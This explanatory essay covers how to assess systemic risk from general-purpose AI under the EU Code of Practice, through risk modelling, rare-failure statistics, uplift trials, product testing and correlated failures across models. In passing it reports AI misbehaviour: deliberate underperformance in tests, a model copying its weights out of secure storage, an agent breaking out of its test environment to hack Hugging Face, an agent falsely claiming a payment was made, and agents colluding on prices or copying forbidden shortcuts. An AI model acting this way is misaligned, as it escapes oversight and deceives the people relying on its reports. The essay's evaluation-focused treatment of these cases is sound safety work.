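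The number of users is on the list too. A study for the Commission's research service proposes it as a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The number of users is a better guide to some harms than to others. If a model occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, twice as many users will probably mean about twice as many victims. For a biological weapon, one skilled and determined user may be enough, so it is more important for the provider to know who has access than how many people do.

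For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code calls the later analysis of these paths "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. It lets the provider decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, which gives the provider a lot of discretion because the scenarios shape all the later work. If nobody writes a scenario in which someone steals the model, testers may spend too little time on what it can do without its safeguards.

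### Evidence from outside the model

Much of the evidence about systemic risk comes from sources other than the model. Suppose a provider worries that criminals will use its model for ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which they lock patient records and demand payment. Incident databases can show how often such attacks already succeed and what they cost. Hospital security staff can explain how they notice intruders. The Code also suggests literature reviews, forecasts, and surveys or interviews with the public, including vulnerable groups.

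It also suggests analysing what other models on the market can do. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, a new one may add little danger. The Code applies this reasoning to theft by exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. However, the argument weakens when several companies release similar models at about the same time, because each can point to the others and none takes responsibility for the danger they added together.

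### What Appendix 3 demands of evaluations

The provider also has to test the model, and Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for the tests in a full risk assessment. A provider can show the required internal validity by using large samples, repeating runs under different conditions and reading transcripts carefully. It can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one, and make the results reproducible by sharing its data and code securely with the AI Office.

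The requirements for elicitation depend on the scenario, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in it. If the attacker is a teenager with a laptop, clever prompts may be enough. If the attacker is a criminal group with its own engineers, testers should also retrain the model and connect it to hacking tools. Testers also have to give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms.

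Evaluators must also attack the safeguards, and do so more extensively the more the provider relies on them. A company that considers its model safe only because of a filter has to test that filter very thoroughly and estimate how likely it is to become less effective.

Appendix 3 also requires test teams to have technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work can demonstrate. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is about as long as the American framework's maximum of 30 calendar days. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies.

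Benchmarks alone can't meet these requirements, because the Code requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. This makes sense because, as Vanschoren points out, fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms, and expert adversaries may find ways around them. During development, providers can use quicker automated tests that don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, and run a fuller assessment if the results are worrying.

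### From a hacking score to expected damage

After the tests, the provider has to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. In March 2025, no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats such as autonomous ransomware attacks, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to fill this gap with nine risk models, each for a different type of cyberattack. Their method multiplies four factors:

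expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They break down the chance of success into the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods.

In the ransomware scenario, for example, suppose the model solved 70% of the 200 hacking tasks, which required it to write exploits for known flaws. The numbers in the table are invented.

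| Step | Without AI | With the model | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | Past cases; judgement about how many newcomers the model attracts |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | Past cases; judgement about how much time the model saves |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% | Past cases; judgement about what the test score means for real hospitals |
| Chance of then reaching the records | 25% | 25% | Past cases; judgement that the model doesn't help here |
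| Chance of locking them before staff react | 40% | 40% | Past cases; judgement that the model doesn't help here |
| Damage per successful attack | €3 million | €4 million | Past cases; judgement that criminals will choose larger targets |
| Expected damage per year | €60 million | €216 million | Multiplication |

No factor rises by more than half, but together they multiply the expected damage by 3.6. The benchmark bears directly on only one of them, the chance of breaking in, and someone still has to judge how much a model that scores 70% on practice targets would help a criminal attack a real hospital. Choosing the scenario and measuring harm in euros were also judgements, and the euro measure leaves out patients who die because doctors can't see their records.

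The provider then has to account for safeguards. If filters and account checks stop 80% of the misuse, and damage falls in proportion, the model adds about €31 million in damage a year instead of €156 million. Tests can measure how often a filter stops the attacks that testers tried. The provider must again use judgement to estimate how quickly criminals would find new attacks or switch to another company's model.

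Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to make judgements of this kind for one of their scenarios. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. They disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks that the AI could solve became harder, which is a serious problem for frontier models because they are the most capable.

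Disagreements about single factors combine to make the damage estimate more uncertain. Suppose the experts' 90% range for each of the four main factors runs from half to twice the central estimate. If their errors are independent, the expected damage of €216 million could range from about €54 million to €864 million, a factor of four in each direction. The lower end is below the €60 million baseline, so the provider couldn't rule out that the model makes no difference. If the experts are wrong about all four factors for the same reason, the estimate could be off by as much as a factor of 16.

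To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to people's, but they predicted a lower total risk and expressed less uncertainty, especially for very capable AI. A provider that relied on them to save money might therefore underestimate the risk and be too sure of the result.

The AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Breaking the risk into factors is still useful, because two experts who disagree about the total can check whether they disagree about the skill of the criminals or the defences of the hospitals, and then look for evidence on that point.

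An average can also hide how severe the worst outcome is. An expected loss of €31 million a year could mean about eight attacks that cost €4 million each, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that costs €31 billion. Insurers can absorb the small attacks, but a government may have to rescue a whole health system after the large one. The Code allows providers to express estimates as probability distributions or as matrices that show probability and severity separately. Either is more informative here than an average.

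### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Some harms result from the model's own mistakes or unauthorised actions during ordinary use. Here, the number of uses can turn a tiny failure rate into a large problem. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 uses. In 1,000 independent trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If a model does something harmful about once in every 100,000 uses, testers will almost certainly not see it happen. But if people use the model a billion times a day, it will happen about 10,000 times a day.

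A clean test result does set an upper limit on the failure rate, which statisticians estimate with the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a billion uses a day, that could mean anywhere from zero to about 3 million failures a day.

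Much larger tests would help, but they soon become impractical. Testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and about 3 billion to show that a billion daily uses will cause fewer than one failure a day.

Testers can detect rare failures with fewer tests if they know when failures are likely. Suppose a model commits a harmful act only when it has access to passwords and an obstacle blocks its work. If this situation arises in one use out of 10,000, and the model commits the act in 10% of those cases, the overall rate is one in 100,000. But if testers recreate the situation 1,000 times, they should see about 100 failures. If they see none, the rate within that situation is probably below 0.3%, which means fewer than about 300 failures a day from this cause at a billion daily uses. But somebody has to think of the situation first,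 and measure or guess how often it occurs.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers deliberately use the model in other ways. An attacker who finds a request that gets past the safeguards will repeat it and share it with others, so an average failure rate over ordinary users is a poor measure of the risk of misuse. It is more useful to measure how well the safeguards withstand a determined attack.

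### Which risks are acceptable?

Under the Code, providers must define "systemic risk tiers" for at least the four mandatory risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a provider can add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For cyber offence, a company might define tier 1 as exploiting known flaws, tier 2 as finding and exploiting new ones, and tier 3 as carrying out a whole intrusion without help. Providers must also outline which safeguards each tier requires and estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of their existing models.

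The provider chooses how much risk to accept but must set the criteria in advance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this keeps the provider from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

The provider also has to leave a safety margin, because testers may have failed to elicit the model's full ability, later updates may make it stronger, and safeguards may fail. Suppose tier 2 begins at a score of 75% on the 200 hacking tasks, and the provider thinks better elicitation could add eight points and later updates another five. It should then apply the tier 2 safeguards starting at 62%, so the model that scored 70% would need them.

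Murray and colleagues object to relying on capability thresholds in this way. A company that adds safeguards whenever a model passes a threshold doesn't know how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a risk estimate and a written justification for the decision to proceed, but it doesn't specify how much expected harm is too much. Two companies with identical evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions while following their own criteria. Because society as a whole bears the risk, there is a good case for officials to set at least an upper limit on expected harm. Murray and colleagues hope that estimates like theirs will eventually help policymakers do this.

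The Code gives benchmark scores a more direct role in one case. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. The provider can then skip independent evaluation for the risk in question. This saves effort on minor updates, but it also gives the provider less reason to elicit the model's best performance, since low scores help the model qualify. The Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty here as well.

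### Monitoring and incident reports

Before or at release, the provider sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would change that judgment. It must update the report if those conditions arise, if the model gets important new tools or uses, or if a serious incident casts doubt on the assessment. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

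To notice such changes, providers monitor how people use their models. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Scale also makes monitoring difficult. Suppose an automatic monitor checks a billion uses a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful uses and wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000, it will raise 9,000 real alarms and about a million false ones each day. Fewer than 1% of the alarms will be real, so the provider needs a second, more accurate check before people review them.

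Serious incidents have strict deadlines, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved or has good reason to suspect it:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain violations of fundamental rights

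The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final version within 60 days after that.

These reports can also improve the risk estimates. The ransomware calculation predicts about 54 successful attacks a year if safeguards don't help, compared with 20 without AI. If the number of attacks hardly changes after the release, the provider was probably too pessimistic, or its safeguards worked. For common harms, this feedback could replace much of the guesswork within a few years. It works less well for open-weight models, because the provider usually can't see how people use their copies.

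### Does the Code neglect rights and social harms?

Hacker and colleagues describe the Code as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. They think the first group got most of what it wanted. The four risks that every provider must assess do not include discrimination, large-scale false information or environmental damage, although these may already affect many people.

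Providers still have to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that providers and the AI Office will give risks to those rights much attention in practice. But providers must describe how they identified risks, so officials can ask why a hiring or lending risk is missing from the list.

A second reply is that the Code can't go further than the AI Act, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Older models also discriminate, and other EU laws apply to some of these harms. For example, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their effects on fundamental rights. This reply explains the Code's priorities but is weaker as a justification for them, since a newer model may be no more biased than an older one and still do more damage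 because companies trust it with more decisions. The Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the "Union market". Violations of dignity or privacy fit that requirement poorly unless courts read "market" broadly, as Hacker and colleagues recommend.

### Does it suit AI agents?

Agents plan and act over many steps with little supervision, which makes them harder to assess before release. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the AI Act tacitly assumes that a model or system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that specific people are responsible for each part. For example, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine shop in an office. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in the company's own offices. But when it moved to the Wall Street Journal's offices, the new customers led it to lose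 more than $1,000, give away a games console and buy live fish.

The Code handles agents better than the Act does. It lists autonomy, tool use, weak human oversight and interactions with other AI systems as sources of risk, and it requires testers to give the model the tools it will probably have in real products. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that the Code demands extensive measures against misuse. The main weakness is that these duties fall on the model's provider. If a customer builds an agent with unusual permissions and doesn't tell the provider, the provider can't test it. The risks of many agents acting together require different methods.

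Agents are also changing faster than the rules. The experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the time horizon of the best models would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Most of the practical adjustment will therefore have to come from the AI Office's guidance.

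### Estimates for harms without precedent

The ransomware estimate could at least start from records of past attacks. There are no comparable records of models escaping human control, and very few cases of people making biological weapons. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* acknowledges that early estimates for such harms must rely heavily on expert opinion. It defends the method by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

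The comparison is only partly reassuring because nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and they use expert opinion to fill the gaps. Estimates of loss-of-control risk have to rely almost entirely on expert opinion. If one expert puts the probability at one in 100 and another at one in 100,000, the average is about one in 200, which mostly reflects the higher estimate.

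The Code lets providers describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of giving a number. This avoids false precision but can hide disagreement, since two people may use the same word for probabilities that differ by a factor of 100. Probability ranges with written reasons are more useful because others can challenge them. For harms that are unprecedented and irreversible, a provider probably shouldn't rely on a low probability estimate alone. Evidence that a model has reached a dangerous capability, together with a wide safety margin, is a firmer basis for requiring stronger safeguards.

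## What do tests with people and whole systems add?

In the ransomware estimate, someone had to judge how much a model that solves 70% of practice tasks would help criminals break into real hospitals. An uplift study can replace part of that judgement with an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who don't. Other evaluators test finished products, because the tools, filters and instructions that a company adds to a model change what people can do with it.

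### How an uplift study works

The participants should resemble the people in the threat model. If a government fears that amateurs could make a biological weapon, researchers should recruit people without laboratory training. Trained biologists might gain less from the same AI system because they already know much of the information in its answers, or more because they notice the mistakes.

The comparison group usually has the internet but no language model. If it had no tools, the AI would get credit for every fact that people could have found through a search engine. Keeping this group away from AI is getting harder because search engines now show AI-written answers and most participants can easily use a chatbot. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Wani, 2026), a note on randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of AI, identifies AI's wide adoption and rapid change as particular problems for such experiments.

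A computer then assigns participants to the groups at random. If participants could choose, people who are more confident with technology might pick the AI group, and they might have done better even without the AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured. A difference in results that is too large to be chance is then good evidence that the AI caused it.

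Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. They decide in advance what counts as success, and the people who grade the work should not know which volunteers had access to AI. Even a well-run study can overstate the danger, because it omits obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker may have a year instead of a few weeks, and a much stronger motive than a paid volunteer.

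### What two biology trials found

Two trials published in February 2026 had very different results. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For example, if the internet group had answered 10% of the questions correctly, the AI group would have answered about 42% correctly (interval 26% to 69%). Experts using only the internet were also tested on four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

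*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two nearly equal groups, one with language models and one with only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together modelled a workflow for producing viruses in the laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group.

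The difference in completion rates is −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +6. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large increase in the share of novices who could complete the work, but it can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a very low rate. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

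The trial had a possible conflict of interest because one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it about the design, but it had no authority over the study. The researchers registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before they knew which group was which, so they had little room to choose an analysis that would please a funder.

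The two results are compatible because the trials measured different skills. A language model can supply most of an answer on a computer, but a novice at a laboratory bench has to handle the equipment, notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. The British institute's finding that AI greatly improved novices' written virus protocols fits this explanation. A government that had only the written results would probably have overestimated how much the models of 2025 helped beginners in a laboratory.

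### How many participants are enough?

The ransomware estimate assumed that a model raises criminals' chance of breaking into a hospital network from 20% to 30%. Researchers could test this on a practice network. Suppose that they give 40 participants the model and 40 only the internet, and that 12 people with the model break in and 8 without it. These are exactly the success rates in the estimate. With n people in each group and success rates p₁ and p₂, the uncertainty of the difference is

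standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n)

The standard error of the difference here is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) = 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 19 points either way, from −9 to +29. The model may have made people slightly worse at the task, made no difference, or more than doubled their success rate.

If the true difference is 10 points, a study of this size has only about an 18% chance of detecting it, meaning that the interval excludes zero. The observed difference would have to reach about 19 points by chance, so a small study that does report an effect will tend to exaggerate it.

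To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, researchers need roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. For success rates of 20% and 30%, that is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Success rate without the new model | Success rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
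| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 28% | 30% | 8,100 |

The third row resembles the laboratory trial. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with about 77 people in each group would have detected the increase only about a fifth of the time. In the last row, the comparison group already has last year's model. If the old model raises success from 20% to 28% and the new one raises it to 30%, researchers would need more than 16,000 people to detect what the new model adds. Trials can measure what AI in general adds to ordinary tools, but seldom the small improvement from one model to the next.

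Studies need even more participants when some of them break the rules. If 30% of the internet group secretly uses a similar model, that group's success rate rises from 20% to 23%, and the difference between the groups shrinks to seven points. The researchers would then need about 620 people in each group instead of 290.

### Cost and models that change within months

The cost depends mostly on the length of the task. If the hacking exercise takes eight hours and participants earn €30 an hour, 80 people cost about €19,000 and 580 people about €140,000, which a government can afford. But the laboratory trial offered each participant 156 hours of sessions. For 580 people, that would be about 90,000 hours, and a laboratory with room for 80 at a time would have to run eight rounds of eight weeks each, which takes more than a year.

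Developers would have replaced the model by the time a long trial finished. A quick trial still takes months to recruit for, run and analyse, so it can rarely finish before a release, even if the government gets the model 30 days early.

A trial that finds a model gives novices a lot of help stays useful after the model is replaced, because a stronger successor with similar safeguards will probably help them at least as much. A trial that finds little or no uplift becomes outdated much faster, because the next model may give more help. Officials should therefore be careful about citing the laboratory trial as evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

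Researchers can save time by preparing the parts of a study that don't depend on the model. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift studies and collected their solutions. They include standard libraries of tasks, and testing infrastructure with numbered versions, so that researchers know exactly what changed between two studies. Several models can also share a comparison group. With 290 people per group, testing three models in separate trials would take six groups (1,740 people), while testing them in one trial would take four (1,160 people).

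Another way to reduce the number of participants needed is to grade progress instead of counting only complete successes. If AI raises the average grade by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual grades vary), about 63 people per group are enough to detect the improvement. But partial progress may not be dangerous, since someone who gets halfway through an intrusion every time has still not broken in.

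### Guidance on running these studies

Uplift studies use methods from fields with long experience of running trials, and some guidance now exists for applying those methods to AI. RAND's 2025 suggestions, for example, draw on psychology, economics, biology and other fields.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard based on four kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook on experiments, plus a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability. In the hacking trial, statistical validity would require enough participants to tell an effect from luck, and internal validity would require that the AI, not some other difference between the groups, caused the result. Construct and external validity mean the same as they do for benchmarks.

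The newest guidance comes from NIST, in the United States. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announced a draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. This draft is devoted to uplift, while RAND's document covers both benchmarks and uplift studies. The draft is still open for comment, so companies can't treat its recommendations as settled yet.

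Uplift studies can measure benefits as well as dangers. NIST says CAISI's work includes studies of how much AI raises productivity and field tests of which systems people prefer in their jobs. The benefits matter for decisions about safeguards, because a strict filter could do more harm than good if a security model helps defenders repair flaws much faster but helps criminals only slightly.

### What changes when a model becomes a product

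An uplift study usually tests the system that researchers give participants. Companies build many different systems on the same model, and each can fail differently. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, traces one weakness through several products. A general-purpose model might make up a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same tendency could invent a refund policy. An agent that can make payments might send a customer the wrong refund.

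An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the product built around a model matters. Suppose a shop's model makes up a refund rule in 5% of conversations. Letting it look up the written policy cuts the rate to 1%, and a filter that catches half of the remaining errors cuts it to 0.5%. But fraudsters who learn how to phrase their requests succeed 20% of the time. The model is the same throughout, and a benchmark of the model alone would not predict any of the last three figures.

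Evaluators need a realistic test environment to find such differences before customers do. Singapore AISI recommends using the system the way its users do, with the same tools and filters. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the test version should too, because an agent may behave differently in its fiftieth conversation with a customer than in its first. Evaluators should also test how the system reacts when tools return garbled data or stop working.

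The environment must be isolated as well as realistic. For the shop, evaluators could build a copy of the payment service that gives the same replies as the real one but moves no money. Isolating a test of a hacking agent is harder, because the agent needs something realistic to attack. Isolation failed when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

### Test cases and grading

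The test cases should match the product's purpose. For a system that writes medical notes, the guidance recommends testing it on summarizing conversations between doctors and patients instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should list the topics, possible failures and levels of difficulty in advance, then choose cases from each category. They should also vary the users, from polite customers with vague questions to people who are trying to trick the system. When there are too few real examples, evaluators can generate more from a good initial set, but experts should check the generated examples and compare them with records of real use.

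Choosing cases from every category makes rare problems visible but distorts the overall average. Suppose the refund agent fails in 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of fraud attempts, and evaluators test 100 of each. The average failure rate in the test is 10.5%. If only 5% of real requests are fraudulent, the failure rate in actual use is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. The shop needs the 2% figure to predict its total errors and the 20% figure to decide whether it can trust the agent with payments.

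The institute recommends combining several grading methods. A fixed rule can compare each refund with the order record. A language model can judge whether the agent explained its decision clearly, which a rule can't do. However, its judgments are sometimes inconsistent and may share the biases of the system it grades. People are the most reliable graders but the slowest, so they could concentrate on the difficult cases.

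Graders should look at what the agent did along the way as well as the final result. If the agent must follow a set procedure, they can check each step in order. If it can choose its own method, the same check would penalise good solutions that the graders hadn't thought of, so they should check milestones instead, such as whether the payment record is correct at the end. They should also compare what the agent did with what it claims to have done. A test that graded only the conversation would pass an agent that told a customer the money was on its way when the payment record showed nothing.

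No single pass mark applies to all such tests. For failures that would be unacceptable however well the system performs otherwise, such as revealing a customer's bank details, Singapore AISI wants developers to fix every case that testers find and retest. For other failures, it suggests comparing the system with its previous version, similar products or people who do the same job. The comparison with people is usually the most informative, because a new version can improve on a bad predecessor and still be worse than the staff it replaces.

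The guidance is mainly for ordinary business applications, and it acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare. A regulator could not test every product built on a popular model, but it could test those with the most users or the most dangerous permissions. Governments can also test the AI products they buy. According to NIST, its testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A buyer is well placed to test a product because it knows how its staff will use the product and can refuse to buy it if it fails.

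### When is a model test enough?

A cheap test of the model can replace a study with people when the model does nearly all the work and a computer can check the result. If an AI agent breaks into a realistic, well-defended practice network by itself, researchers don't need 580 volunteers to show that it could help a novice, because the novice would only have to choose a target and start the agent. They would still need to test whether the public version of the product allows such an attack.

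Failure is harder to interpret than success. If a model completes nine of an attack's ten steps perfectly but always fails at one, its score for complete attacks is zero. But if the failed step is easy for a person, such as making a convincing phone call, a person and the model together could succeed every time. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring each step separately and asking which failed steps a human attacker could do.

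A model test can also overstate how much help people get. In Zhang's trial, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best help available. A benchmark would have been a poor guide to what those novices could do. It may be a better guide to what skilled users could do, or to what novices could do with a future product that needs less skilful prompting. In laboratory work, a benchmark could be a poor guide even to what skilled users could do, because part of the task is physical.

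Governments could run occasional large trials with several models and use benchmarks in between. Suppose that models with benchmark scores of 40, 60 and 80 raise novices' success rates by 2, 5 and 15 percentage points. A new model that scores 70 would probably add about 10 points, although each measured figure has a wide margin of error. The earlier trials would be little help in estimating the uplift from a model that scores 95, so officials would need to run a new trial.

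## How can risks from many AI systems acting together be measured?

Uplift trials and product tests examine one AI system at a time. To assess systemic risk in the wide sense, an evaluator also has to measure the connections between systems, users and institutions.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws on 86 papers selected from 1,781 documents and identifies 13 categories of risk, from warfare and loss of control to economic disruption and environmental damage. It uses the EU's definition of systemic risk. It does not judge how plausible each risk is, so an evaluator can use the list to find gaps in a plan but not to decide what to measure first. The paper also observes that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually.

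Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where they shouldn't, as when pricing agents for competing shops keep prices high. Shared failures and spreading errors can occur whatever the agents' goals are.

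| Mechanism | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | Many hospitals rely on one model, which stops working | How often systems fail together |
| Spreading behaviour | An agent copies another agent's forbidden shortcut | How many more agents each case affects |
| Conflict or collusion | Agents compete for one budget, or keep prices high | The result for the whole group |
| Slow dependence | Staff forget how to work without AI | How much work continues when the AI is off |

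### Shared failure

Suppose ten firms each use AI to process payments, and each firm's system fails on 1% of days. As with the ten banks' trading models, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 10⁻²⁰ if failures are independent and 1% if one shared model causes them all. Many real cases probably lie between these extremes. In the middle column of this table, a shared fault stops all ten firms on 0.1% of days, and their other failures have separate causes.

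| | Independent failures | One-tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that all ten fail on a given day | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected number of such days in ten years | Practically none | 3 or 4 | 36 or 37 |

For two systems with failure rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both fail:

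P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Let ρ be the correlation between two systems' failures. If each fails 1% of the time and ρ is 0.3, they fail together about 0.3% of the time, which is about 30 times as often as if their failures were independent.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of systems are not enough to determine how often three or more systems fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of the questions in a test, and any two of them fail together on a quarter, as independent models would. All three could fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. An evaluator therefore has to count joint failures directly.

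### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Measurements suggest that using models from several companies reduces shared failures less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because models that all answer correctly will seem to share an error if the key is wrong.

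Chen found that every model in a pool of 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. Voting, or any other method of choosing one of these models' answers, could therefore score at most 94.8% on this set.

Voting can do much worse than that limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

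Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. In 15 open-weight models, they used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. Mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is small because the term p₁p₂ in the formula remains even if the correlation falls to zero, so a less accurate partner can cancel out the gain from diversity.

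An evaluator can find some shared errors without an answer key by showing two models a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, which are harder for users to notice.

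AI systems that make similar judgements can have large combined effects even if none of them malfunctions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen language models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had chosen independently at random. This shows that applying to more firms helps much less when their models have similar preferences. It doesn't measure how many applicants were rejected unfairly, because some may have been poorly qualified.

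These studies measure wrong answers and similar ratings, not outages. If one provider's data centre loses power, a hospital that has a contract with another provider can probably keep working. Having several providers should therefore protect better against outages than against shared mistakes.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

An error too small to matter in one system can grow as it passes through others. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested how well the model could still answer factual questions from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining accuracy, which could easily seem tolerable in a test of a single rewrite. GPT-3.5 is old, so this rate is a poor guide to current models, but any error that accumulates would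 compound in the same way.

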